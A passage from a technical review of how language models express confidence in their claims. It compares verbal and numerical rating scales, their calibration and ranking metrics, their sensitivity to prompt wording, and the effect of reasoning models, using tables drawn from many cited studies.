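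Ratings like these would be most useful in report-writing agents, since a reader can't check every statement in a long report. Yuan, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation*, describe an agent that plans a report, searches the web for each part, and prints a confidence score after most statements. The score comes from a part of the search model that the researchers trained to predict confidence from the evidence gathered so far, so a prompt alone would not produce it.

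In their sample report on three investors, some scores may not be specific to the statements they accompany. Six statements in a row in the section on Charlie Munger have a confidence of 3, including one about his well-known advice to invest only within one's "circle of competence". The search model gives one score for its answer to a query, so the repeated 3s could come from several statements sharing the score of a single answer.

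Yuan and colleagues measured calibration only on separate research questions. Their system had a normalized ECE of 0.34, compared with 0.36 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 0.39 for GPT-4o and up to 0.53 for other models without this training. They did not check the tagged statements in the reports against the facts, so it is unknown whether a statement tagged 8 is more likely to be true than one tagged 3.

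## Words, percentages and other scales

The prompts described so far ask for decimals, whole numbers from 0 to 10, or phrases such as "very good chance". None of the experiments on long answers changes only the scale, so the evidence on scales comes mostly from short answers, where a model answers one trivia, science or multiple-choice question and rates that answer. Applying these results to claims in a long answer is an inference. It is fairly safe when a model rates one claim per request, since that resembles rating a short answer. It is weaker for a list of 30 claims or for tags in running text, where the model's input includes the scores it has already given.

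The best scale can also depend on whether the priority is how well the model uses it, how reliably a program can read it, or how well a person understands it.

### Words against numbers

In 2023, Tian and colleagues compared words and numbers as ways for five chat models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to express confidence. Depending on the prompt, the model either gave a probability with its answer or chose a phrase from a list that ran from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance".

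Calculating an ECE requires a numerical value for each phrase, and the researchers tried two sources for these values. The first was a social media survey in which 123 people said what probability each phrase suggested to them. The second was the model's accuracy when it used each phrase on a separate set of questions. If 55% of the answers it called "likely" were right, "likely" counted as 0.55. Phrases the model never used on those questions kept their survey value.

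The table shows GPT-4's ECE on three question sets.

| GPT-4's rating | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number, one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Number, four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |
| Phrase, survey values | 0.051 | 0.148 | 0.241 |
| Phrase, values from the model's record | 0.056 | 0.028 | 0.082 |

Tian and colleagues conclude that models express uncertainty at least as well in numbers as in words. That is true of their best numerical prompts, which had the model give several guesses before rating them, while the phrase prompt allowed only one. With one guess each, phrases scored using survey values had the lower ECE in 8 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, so calibration was about even. Numbers did better in 11 of the 15 on the paper's other measure, which is based on accuracy when the model answers only the questions it is surest of.

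Assigning each phrase a value based on the model's own record lowered the ECE in 13 of the 15 combinations. Much of the error in a verbal rating can therefore come from the table that converts phrases to values, and anyone with labelled answers can correct that table without changing the prompt.

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) includes a cleaner comparison of formats, as a side question. The main prompt had ten labels, each with a range, such as "Likely" (0.6–0.7) and "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0). The appendix tested two variants: one used the labels without the ranges, and the other asked for a decimal such as 0.95. The models had about 32 billion parameters and answered 1,000 questions from each of two trivia-style datasets.

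The averages below cover seven of the eight models that appear in all three conditions. They omit Qwen3 in its reasoning mode because its row in the main results is identical to another model's, which looks like a copying error.

| Format | TriviaQA: ECE | AUROC | NonambigQA: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label with range | 0.104 | 0.738 | 0.277 | 0.696 |
| Label alone | 0.101 | 0.749 | 0.259 | 0.704 |
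| Decimal | 0.157 | 0.775 | 0.335 | 0.719 |

Decimals had the worst calibration but the best ranking. Their AUROC was higher than the main prompt's in 10 of the 14 comparisons, by as much as 0.107. Yoon and colleagues mention only the poor calibration and call decimals unsuitable for reliable confidence estimates. Someone who wants to find the weakest claims, or who can recalibrate the scores, might reasonably prefer decimals.

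The formats themselves cause part of the calibration gap. If "Almost certain" counts as 0.95, the middle of its range, a model that always chooses it reports 95% confidence, while a model writing decimals can report 100%. This can explain a difference of at most 0.05, but the ECE of one model, R1-Distill-Qwen, rose by 0.185 on NonambigQA.

Adding ranges to the labels made little difference on average. It worsened calibration for the four non-reasoning models on both datasets, but improved it in five of the six comparisons for reasoning models.

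In a third comparison, Jang, Cho and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3.1-8B to state its confidence in different forms. These served as baselines in *Reliable Decision-Making via Calibration-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* for a system that bases its answers on retrieved documents. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the ECE was 0.319 for numbers from 0 to 100, 0.161 for numbers from 0 to 10 and 0.159 for words. The researchers suggest that models have trouble interpreting precise numbers and that words avoid the problem, but numbers from 0 to 10 did almost as well as words.

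Their results on open questions look very different. On Natural Questions and WebQA, words had an ECE of 0.44 to 0.47, compared with 0.18 to 0.19 for the scale from 0 to 10. Words also had a much lower AUROC, at 0.56 to 0.57 compared with 0.67 to 0.73.

The list of words may explain the poor results. Its 11 levels, from lowest to highest, are: "Unlikely, Doubtful, Uncertain, Ambiguous, Probable, Likely, Possible, Specified, Confirmed, Certain, Inevitable". "Possible" ranks above "likely", and "specified" isn't a degree of probability at all. A worked example with a level of "10/11" suggests that a word's position in the list sets its score. If so, a model that uses "possible" in its ordinary sense gets too high a score. Jang and colleagues' results therefore show mainly that a badly chosen list of words performs poorly.

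### Round numbers

Models use few of the 101 values on a scale from 0 to 100. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six main models on MMLU, school-level arithmetic problems from GSM8K and the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. Each model answered every question and rated its confidence in the answer with a whole number, from 0 for no confidence to 100 for absolute certainty. The three most common scores made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of each model's ratings.

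| Model | Commonest score | Share of ratings | Accuracy at that score | Share of three commonest scores | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% | 85% | 85.3% | 0.88 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 36% | 79% | 78.2% | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51% | 83% | 88.6% | 0.82 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 39% | 76% | 81.5% | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% | 79% | 92.1% | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 56% | 71% | 90.3% | 0.74 |

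No model used more than 28 different numbers, and 89 to 96% of the ratings were multiples of five, which make up about a fifth of the scale. Each model was also overconfident at the score it used most. About one in five of the claims that Gemini 3.1 Pro rated as absolutely certain were wrong.

Dai and Wang think models favour these numbers because they are common in training text. Where the two open models they examined were about to give a score, multiples of five held over 92% of the probability among the most likely next tokens. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it. A model that is confident in most of its answers would also give mostly high scores, and people round their estimates too.

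GPT-5.2 scored 78% on GSM8K and Gemini 3.1 Pro 75%, which is surprisingly low for strong models on school arithmetic. If strict marking rejected some correct answers, part of the models' apparent overconfidence comes from marking errors.

### How ties limit the ranking

Clustering matters because claims with the same score have no order. Suppose a model's evidence for six claims would justify ratings of 98, 97, 94 and 93 for the four true ones and 92 and 91 for the two false ones. This ranking is perfect. Now round each rating to the nearest step on a coarser scale:

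| Scale | True claims | False claims | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 98, 97, 94, 93 | 92, 91 | 1.00 |
| 0 to 20 | 20, 19, 19, 19 | 18, 18 | 1.00 |
| 0 to 10 | 10, 10, 9, 9 | 9, 9 | 0.75 |
| 0 to 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 0.50 |

Pairing each true claim with each false one gives eight pairs. On the scale from 0 to 10, the true claim scores higher in four pairs and ties in the other four, so the AUROC is (4 + 4 × ½) / 8 = 0.75. Four claims tie for the lowest score, so an editor with time to check two of them will find one of the two errors on average.

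A fine scale helps only if the model uses it. If the model rates all six claims 95, a scale from 0 to 100 also gives an AUROC of 0.5. But a few well-chosen values can be very informative. GPT-5.2 used just three numbers for 85% of its ratings and still reached an AUROC of 0.88.

Yoon and colleagues give a different account of ties. One of their reasoning models had a slightly lower AUROC than a non-reasoning model that mostly used two values (0.767 against 0.769), and they attribute this to the reasoning model's wider variety of scores. A difference of 0.002 hardly needs an explanation, and variety alone would not produce one. AUROC counts ties as half, so breaking them at random leaves it unchanged on average. It falls only if the finer scores tend to rank incorrect claims above correct ones.

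Using only two confidence values can make a model look better than it is at ranking its answers. On multiple-choice questions, non-reasoning models tended to write 95% when the answer they had worked out was among the options. When it wasn't, they picked the nearest option and wrote 85%. The missing answer was a sign that something was wrong. Claims in a biography come with no such hint, so multiple-choice tests may overstate how well a model's confidence ranks the claims in a long answer.

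### The 0-to-20 scale

Dai and Wang mainly recommend replacing the scale from 0 to 100 with one from 0 to 20. They base this on meta-d′, a measure psychologists use to test how well people's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones.

To calculate it in the paper's simplified form, choose a cut-off and call every rating above it "high". Then find the share of right answers with a high rating, $H$, and the share of wrong answers with a high rating, $F$. Convert each share to a position on the standard bell curve and subtract:

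$$\text{meta-}d' = \Phi^{-1}(H)-\Phi^{-1}(F)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the conversion, which turns 50% into 0 and 84% into about 1. If 90% of a model's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones have high ratings, meta-d′ is 1.28 − (−0.25) = 1.53. If the two shares are equal, confidence at that cut-off doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and meta-d′ is 0. Giving high ratings more freely raises both shares, so it doesn't by itself improve meta-d′.

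For the comparison of scales, Dai and Wang added a seventh model, Llama-3-8B.

| Scale | Average of seven models | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 1.34 | 1.68 | 1.30 | 1.22 |
| 0 to 10 | 1.45 | 1.75 | 1.40 | 1.35 |
| 0 to 20 | 1.59 | 1.92 | 1.52 | 1.48 |
| 0 to 50 | 1.49 | 1.80 | 1.44 | 1.38 |
| 0 to 100 | 1.51 | 1.84 | 1.42 | 1.40 |

The scale from 0 to 20 performed best for every model, and accuracy on the questions barely changed. In tests on one or two of the models, the scale kept its advantage with more random sampling and when the request was reworded. People, by contrast, do best with five to seven categories, according to psychological research that Dai and Wang cite.

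However, the gain is small. If 40% of wrong answers have high ratings, a rise in meta-d′ from 1.51 to 1.59 increases the share of right answers with high ratings from 89.6% to 90.9%. Dai and Wang instead emphasise the ratio of meta-d′ to another measure, d′. In psychology, d′ describes how well a person does the task itself, but they calculate both numbers from the confidence scores, with different cut-offs. For Llama 4 Maverick, the ratio rises from 0.82 to 0.89 partly because d′ falls, so meta-d′ is easier to interpret here.

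Some of the difference in meta-d′ between scales may also come from the cut-offs. After converting every scale to run from 0 to 1, Dai and Wang count a rating as high if it is above 0.9 or, in a second version, above 0.95. With the first cut-off, 95 is high on the scale from 0 to 100, and 19 and 20 are high on the scale from 0 to 20. On the scale from 0 to 10, only 10 is high, because 9 converts to exactly 0.9. Changing the scale therefore changes which answers can count as high. AUROC needs no cut-off and would settle this, but Dai and Wang report it only for the standard scale.

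The scale from 0 to 20 also had the lowest ECE for all six main models, but this result depends heavily on the bins. Dai and Wang recalculated ECE on MMLU for two models, using bins that each hold the same number of answers:

| Model | Scale | ECE, bins of equal width | ECE, bins of equal size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0 to 100 | 0.082 | 0.051 |
| | 0 to 20 | 0.054 | 0.048 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 to 100 | 0.115 | 0.078 |
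| | 0 to 20 | 0.082 | 0.075 |

The shorter scale lowers the expected calibration error by about 0.03 with equal-width bins, but by only 0.003 when each bin holds the same number of items, so nearly all of the apparent improvement disappears.

Calibration did not improve in a separate test from *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how to make models decline questions they would get wrong. In this preliminary check, GPT-4o mini rated its answers to the short questions in PopQA on four scales.

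| Scale | Brier score | ECE | Correlation with token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| 0 to 20 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| 0% to 100% | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.54 |

The ratings were poor on every scale. The model got about 38% of the questions right, so a constant rating of 0.38 would have had a Brier score of 0.24. Zong and colleagues conclude that the scale makes no real difference. It may make a small one, since scores from 0 to 20 followed the model's own token probabilities slightly more closely (last column). But they don't report AUROC, so we can't tell whether the shorter scale ranks answers better.

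The two studies use different models, questions and measures, and PopQA's open questions are closer to biographical claims than multiple-choice exam questions are. A scale from 0 to 20 is unlikely to do harm and might rank claims a little better than one from 0 to 100. Dai and Wang say that their findings may not extend to open-ended writing.

### Moved and irregular ranges

If most of a model's ratings fall between 80 and 100, one could try to spread them out by offering only that part of the scale. Dai and Wang tried something similar, raising the bottom of the scale to 20, 40 or 60 while keeping the top at 100. Each time, they told the model that the lowest number meant no confidence at all.

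Starting the scale at 20 changed little. Starting it at 60 lowered meta-d′ for every main model, from 1.84 to 1.38 for GPT-5.2 and from 1.22 to 0.85 for Qwen3-30B. The models didn't spread their ratings across the new range. The middle 90% of GPT-5.2's ratings covered about 12 points on the standard scale but only about 3 on the scale from 60 to 100.

The fixed cut-off of 0.9 probably exaggerates the damage. On a scale from 60 to 100, a rating of 95 converts to (95 − 60) / 40 = 0.875, which is no longer above the cut-off. If a model kept writing 95 on this scale, its usual high score would be counted as low. The same error would occur in practice in a program that converts ratings using the scale defined in the prompt.

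Irregular ranges test whether a model follows the scale or defaults to familiar numbers. With ranges such as 0 to 73 and 14 to 86, between 69% and 83% of the ratings were still multiples of five, and meta-d′ fell by 0.13 to 0.20. Results were worst with the narrow range from 3 to 38. Between 9% and 21% of the ratings fell clearly outside it, depending on the model, and meta-d′ dropped to between 0.78 and 1.45.

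Even lowering the top of the scale from 100 to 97 reduced meta-d′ slightly for all six models. A scale from 0 to a familiar number avoids these problems, and there seems to be no reason to use an unusual range for rating claims.

### What a program can read

A program can easily extract numbers if the prompt is strict about their format. In Dai and Wang's pilot tests, about 8% of replies contained a decimal or a range such as "85–90" when the prompt didn't ask for a whole number. When it did, and the scale ran from 0 to 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, almost no ratings fell outside the scale.

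The prompt should also state what both ends of the scale mean. In preliminary tests for *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026), some models reversed the scale and gave higher numbers to less likely events. A program can't detect this, because a 90 on a reversed scale looks like any other 90.

A fixed list of phrases works nearly as well as numbers, but a program that reads the answers has to match the entire label. In the list that Yoon and colleagues use, "likely" also occurs inside "Unlikely", "Highly unlikely" and "Highly likely", so a search for "likely" would confuse all four. When their models occasionally didn't use the required format, the researchers sent a second request for only the answer and label.

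Confidence words are much harder to extract when the model works them into its prose. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to pick out the statements in an answer and judge how certain each one sounded. Its judgements on 100 answers correlated closely with the researchers' own (Spearman correlation 0.92). But this adds another model and another source of error to a pipeline that may already use a model to split the answer into claims.

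A hedge may apply to a different claim from the one being rated. In one study, a model wrote that Woody Allen directed the film *Anything Else*, but that it was uncertain whether he was the sole director. A program that looks for words that express doubt could wrongly lower the score for the claim that he directed it.

### What the words mean to models

Verbal labels work best if the model and the reader give them the same meaning. Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models what probability each of 11 expressions stood for, from "impossible" to "certain". They compared the replies with average values from 20 studies of people.

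The models put the words in the same order as people do, and they agreed almost perfectly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave most of the other words higher values than people did. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for models and 37 for people. Models disagreed with one another most about that word, and so do people, who tend to take it to mean either a very small chance or a nearly even one.

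In the human studies, the percentages given for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85. For the models, they add up to about 96. Exact opposites would add up to 100, so models may treat the two words more like exact opposites than people do.

A second test by Petridis and colleagues checks whether a model is consistent with itself. The model converts a number to a word or phrase, then, in a new request, converts that phrase back to a number. If 70 becomes "likely" and "likely" becomes 75, the error is 5. A model that always answered 50 would have an average error of about 25.

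| Model | Average error in points |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4o | 7.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 27.7 |

The best models use probability words coherently, but Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B did worse than a model that ignores the question. Many of the long-answer experiments use small models like these, and letting such a model choose its own words is risky. Jiang and colleagues' list of six phrases gives a percentage for each, so the model doesn't have to decide what the phrases mean.

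Asking for an explanation made most models' values more stable from one attempt to the next, but increased the differences between models. It also occasionally caused large errors: in one attempt, gpt-oss-20b gave "almost certain" a probability of 1% because it had started to estimate how often the prompt's wording would occur in ordinary text.

These tests present the words without a claim. Petridis and colleagues cite work by Belem and colleagues in which models gave the same expression a higher probability when it came with a statement they treated as true. The probability a model assigns to "likely" by itself may therefore differ from the probability it uses the word for when rating a claim about Marie Curie.

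Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, used psychological studies to collect the values people assign to 115 expressions of uncertainty. They then had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 answer questions and express their uncertainty in words. To score an answer, they looked up the value of each expression in it and averaged the values if there were several.

These scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset. The exception was GPT-4o on GSM8K, where the AUROC was below 0.5, so wrong answers tended to come with more confident words than right ones. Duan and colleagues conclude that the values people assign to confidence words often don't match how a model uses them.

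Duan and colleagues' remedy resembles Tian and colleagues' second conversion table. An algorithm learns the value of each expression for a particular model from answers already marked right or wrong, and it estimates the values of rare expressions partly from others with similar meanings. They report that the learned values rank answers about as well as methods that draw several samples, though the model answers only once. The method needs labelled answers for every model, and they haven't shown that values learned from exam questions work for claims in a biography.

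Choosing the right word is a separate skill from knowing what it means. Eikema and colleagues asked three small open models to add expressions of uncertainty to short answers, then compared the words with how consistently each model repeated the answer. On their scale, 0.5 means the words have no relation to consistency and 1 means a perfect match. The models scored 0.55 to 0.59, slightly above the 0.52 or 0.53 they got without the instruction. After training with hedges inside the sentence, they scored 0.71 to 0.79. Like other measures of consistency, this one doesn't show whether the answers were true.

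### What a reader understands

Models use "unlikely" for higher probabilities than people do, so a reader who sees it beside a claim will probably infer a lower chance than the model meant. Petridis and colleagues found weak evidence that this gap between models and people is larger for negative words such as "unlikely" and "improbable" than for positive ones. Underestimating the chance that a claim is true is fairly harmless for someone checking an answer, because it leads them to check more. "Possible" is a worse label, since two readers may interpret it quite differently.

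Researchers also assign different probabilities to the same phrase. "Unlikely" means 0.3 to 0.4 in Yoon and colleagues' prompt, but 0.2 to 0.3 in the table that Eikema and colleagues take from studies of people. Jiang and colleagues set "very good chance" at 0.8, while Yoon and colleagues put it between 0.7 and 0.8. A product that shows such labels should also show the percentage.

The reader doesn't have to see the scale the model used. A program can turn 19 out of 20 into 95%, or turn a phrase from a fixed list into its number. It can also correct the number before showing it. In Dai and Wang's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 79% of the time when it gave a rating of 100, so on similar questions "about 80%" would serve a reader better than the model's own figure.

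## How ratings differ between models and with the wording of the request

A model with a stable estimate of how likely a claim is to be true should give the same number when asked "How likely is this claim to be correct?" and "What is the probability that this claim is true?", and one minus that number when asked "How likely is it to be wrong?" Researchers have tested whether models do this almost entirely on short answers, so applying these results to the claims in a biography is again an inference.

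### Asking again about the same answers

In September 2026, Meyer and colleagues tested how wording affects ratings when the answers stay the same. They took the 99 trivia answers that DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 had each given and rated in a follow-up request, and asked for the ratings again in two other ways. The paraphrase asked for the probability, from 0 to 100, that the answer was correct. The reversed question asked for the probability that it was incorrect, and the researchers subtracted the reply from one. For example, a model that gives the claim about Curie's 1912 prize a 0.8 chance of being correct should give it a 0.2 chance of being incorrect. If it replies 0.3 instead, the converted rating is 0.7, and the two ratings differ by 0.1.

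| Model | New request | Average change | Changed by at least 0.2 | Crossed 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | Paraphrase | 0.084 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| | Reversed question | 0.043 | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Paraphrase | 0.053 | 6.1% | 4.0% |
| | Reversed question | 0.066 | 7.1% | 6.1% |

The last column counts answers whose rating crossed 0.8. A program that shows answers rated above 0.8 and holds back the rest would have treated four to nine of the 99 answers differently. At the same rates, one to three claims would switch sides in an answer with 30 claims.

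Reversing the question moved DeepSeek's ratings about half as much as paraphrasing it did, but moved Sonnet's slightly more. If the original request asked for a decimal, the paraphrase may also have changed the scale, so the 0.084 change may not be due only to wording.

The experiment didn't repeat the original request word for word, which would have been a useful control. DeepSeek rated its answers at temperature 0, so the new wording probably caused most of the changes in its ratings. Sonnet's interface didn't allow that setting, so some of its ratings might have changed even with the same request.

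### Studies that find a smaller effect

Ratings look steadier in *Look It Up* (Kale, 2026), a study of models with built-in web search. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 100 factual questions, such as who was president of Mozambique in 1996, under two prompts. One told them to rate their confidence in the answer between 0 and 1, and the other to accompany the answer with a confidence score between 0 and 1. The Pearson correlation between the two sets of ratings, which is 1 when they lie exactly on a rising straight line, was 0.85 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for Sonnet without web search, and 0.84 and 0.86 with it. The models gave the answer and the rating in one reply, so some of the remaining disagreement may come from answers that changed between prompts.

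Zong and colleagues tried four paraphrases of the request with GPT-4o mini on about 14,000 short questions from PopQA. The Brier score stayed between roughly 0.33 and 0.35, with overlapping confidence intervals. The score was similarly stable on multiple-choice exam questions, but there they took the median of ten replies to each question, which removes much of the variation a single request would show. They compared only overall scores, not the ratings of individual answers.

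The largest test is by Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, with 11 models and four sets of short questions. Their measure of robustness is

$$\text{robustness}=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{SD}_i$$

where $\mathrm{SD}_i$ is the standard deviation of the ratings for question $i$ across the wordings that led to equivalent answers. Stated confidence scored 0.986. But in this test the researchers reworded only the instruction to answer ("Answer the question", "Provide an answer for the question") and left the request for confidence alone.

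When Xia and colleagues instead used seven versions of the confidence request, robustness fell to 0.913, meaning the average standard deviation rose about sixfold, from 0.014 to 0.087. Again, not all of this variation comes from wording, since the seven versions include three numerical scales and two lists of phrases. Larger models gave more consistent ratings. Models with up to 32 billion parameters had the most trouble, especially when they had to choose a lettered option from a list of phrases.

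A robustness of 0.96 or 0.98 is further from perfect than it sounds, because the re-asking experiment would have scored about the same, and up to 9% of its answers crossed the threshold. The standard deviation of two ratings is half the difference between them, so the experiment's average changes of 0.043 to 0.084 correspond to a robustness between 0.979 and 0.958.

An average can also hide very unstable cases. When Xia and colleagues asked a 123-billion-parameter Mistral model which element has the symbol Ti, it gave equivalent answers under all ten wordings, but its confidence was 1.00 under five of them and 0.00 under the other five. The question gives titanium's atomic number, 22, as its atomic weight, which may have confused the model.

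### Why both results can hold

Suppose a model rates the ten claims from the first passage about Curie, of which eight are true and two are false, under two wordings:

| Claim | Label | First wording | Second wording | Crosses 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | 0.95 | 0.95 | |
| 2 | True | 0.95 | 0.90 | |
| 3 | True | 0.90 | 0.95 | |
| 4 | True | 0.90 | 0.90 | |
| 5 | True | 0.85 | 0.75 | Yes |
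| 6 | True | 0.85 | 0.75 | Yes |
| 7 | True | 0.75 | 0.85 | Yes |
| 8 | True | 0.75 | 0.85 | Yes |
| 9 | False | 0.30 | 0.20 | |
| 10 | False | 0.20 | 0.30 | |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.95, higher than any that Kale found, and the average change is 0.07. Yet four of the ten claims cross the threshold. The correlation comes mostly from the two low ratings, which are far below the others under both wordings, so it stays high even when the other ratings change.

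The overall scores don't change. Both columns contain the same ratings for the true claims and the same for the false ones, in a different order, so both have a Brier score of 0.0325 and an AUROC of 1. A comparison of overall scores, like the one with GPT-4o mini, would not show the difference.

Correlation is also unaffected by a uniform shift. If the second wording lowered every rating in the first column by 0.06, the correlation would be exactly 1, but claims 5 and 6 would fall from 0.85 to 0.79 and no longer be above the threshold.

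The number of decisions that change depends on how many ratings lie near the threshold. Models give many ratings between 0.75 and 0.95, so a small change in ratings can move many claims across a threshold of 0.8. No claim in the example would cross a threshold of 0.5. An editor who always checks the two lowest-rated claims would check the same two under both wordings.

### Examples and remarks in the prompt

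The rest of the prompt can affect ratings even when the question stays the same. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) tests the effect of placing criticism, approval or irrelevant text before the request. All three raised the models' stated confidence but weakened its relation to their token probabilities.

The model's ratings also changed with the example scores in the prompt. They bunched together when all the examples had the same score, and rose when the example scores were very high. Examples that show a model how to format a list of claims should therefore have varied scores, since examples that are all scored 0.95 could also teach it to give similarly high ratings.

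Wording can also affect whether stated ratings look better or worse than token probabilities. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept the answers, stated ratings and labels of five small open models fixed, and changed only the text that preceded the answer when they measured its token probabilities. Token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.568 when the answer followed the bare question, and 0.757 when it followed the original prompt, which asked for a guess and its probability. The stated ratings had an average of 0.702. In eight of 20 combinations of model and dataset, the change of text clearly reversed which method ranked the answers better. These were also short answers, but a study of long answers that uses token probabilities as its baseline must also choose what text to put before the answer.

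### Reasoning and non-reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Yoon and colleagues compared six of them with non-reasoning versions of the same models, using the main prompt from their study, with labels and ranges, for both groups. They tested the models on TriviaQA, NonambigQA, and the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of two multiple-choice exams, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA.

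The reasoning model had a better ECE, Brier score and AUROC than the non-reasoning model in 33 of 36 combinations of model and dataset. Without Qwen3, whose results again duplicate another model's, it did better in 27 of 30. In the three exceptions, all on multiple-choice exams, the non-reasoning model had the higher AUROC.

The table shows three pairs on the trivia questions, with the non-reasoning model before the reasoning one in each cell.

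| Pair | Dataset | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 / R1-Distill-Qwen | TriviaQA | 0.718 / 0.727 | 0.129 / 0.042 | 0.769 / 0.782 |
| | NonambigQA | 0.517 / 0.491 | 0.297 / 0.195 | 0.720 / 0.749 |
| GLM-4 / GLM-Z1 | TriviaQA | 0.814 / 0.824 | 0.084 / 0.029 | 0.675 / 0.777 |
| | NonambigQA | 0.640 / 0.570 | 0.246 / 0.209 | 0.643 / 0.721 |
| EXAONE-3.5 / EXAONE-Deep | TriviaQA | 0.715 / 0.687 | 0.130 / 0.104 | 0.749 / 0.763 |
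| | NonambigQA | 0.511 / 0.452 | 0.302 / 0.288 | 0.721 / 0.743 |

The reasoning models had lower ECE because they were less overconfident, not because their answers were better. All three were less accurate on NonambigQA. If the ratings on NonambigQA were too high throughout, the average rating fell from about 0.81 to 0.69 in the Qwen pair, 0.89 to 0.78 in the GLM pair and 0.81 to 0.74 in the EXAONE pair. The improvement in ranking was large only for GLM. In the other two pairs AUROC rose by 0.013 to 0.029, so someone looking for the weakest claims would gain little from switching to the reasoning model.

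To find the cause, Yoon and colleagues removed parts of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning and had the model rate its answer from what was left.

| Reasoning available | TriviaQA: ECE / AUROC | NonambigQA: ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.042 / 0.782 | 0.195 / 0.749 |
| Without explicit reasoning about confidence | 0.063 / 0.763 | 0.187 / 0.718 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" | 0.109 / 0.837 | 0.262 / 0.784 |
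| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 / 0.734 | 0.341 / 0.728 |
| None | 0.150 / 0.689 | 0.359 / 0.618 |

Telling a model to think about its confidence made little difference. Exploring alternatives and going back over earlier steps mattered most. Without them, calibration was about as poor as with no reasoning. Removing the hedging phrases made the model more overconfident, but its ratings ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably, because it then used mainly two ratings and answers given the lower one were usually wrong.

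The result for alternatives needs some caution because GPT-4.1 edited the reasoning to keep only what directly supported the final answer, leaving the model with a one-sided argument. Almost any rater would become more confident after reading only the case in favour. The test does show that the model uses the contrary evidence in its reasoning, but a model that naturally reasons without considering alternatives might not be as overconfident.

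Two other findings support the explanation. When the researchers cut the reasoning short at different points, the reasoning models' calibration improved steadily as they were given more of it, while the non-reasoning models' did not. Adding three examples of slow, exploratory reasoning to the prompt also helped non-reasoning models, without any training. On TriviaQA, AUROC rose from 0.714 to 0.784 for Qwen2.5, from 0.631 to 0.796 for GLM-4 and from 0.712 to 0.798 for EXAONE-3.5. These starting scores are lower than the same models' scores in the main comparison, and measured from those, the gains shrink to 0.015, 0.121 and 0.049.

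### When more reasoning doesn't help

When Yoon and colleagues made reasoning models think for longer by adding "Wait," to the end of their reasoning, calibration did not reliably improve. In *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort.

On some tasks, reasoning makes ratings worse. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6's ECE on logic problems was 0.341 when it gave ratings before solving them and 0.472 when it gave them afterward. Its AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695. Ratings changed less on TriviaQA, which is closer to the facts in a biography. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash's overconfidence on climate statements grew from 6 to 21 percentage points as its reasoning budget increased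 from 0 to 384 tokens. However, the correct answer in that test was the confidence level human experts had assigned to a statement, rather than whether the statement was true.

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) also finds that ECE rises with deeper reasoning, by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude, but only on questions that the models got wrong at every depth. Any increase in confidence on these questions raises ECE, while the same increase might have improved calibration on the correct answers that were left out. By contrast, *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) finds that longer reasoning lowers confidence and improves calibration on tasks with several solutions.

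Reasoning may help when the model uses it to consider alternatives and hurt when the model uses it to argue further for its first idea. This would fit the results from removing parts of the reasoning, but none of these studies tests it across tasks.

Xia and colleagues found that reasoning models were no better calibrated than non-reasoning models. On TriviaQA, the reasoning models' stated ratings had a higher average ECE (0.46 against 0.35) but also a higher AUROC (0.66 against 0.59), and the pattern was the same on all four datasets. The only reasoning models, though, were two from Mistral with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The non-reasoning group included much larger models from several developers, so the matched pairs are better evidence about the effect of reasoning.

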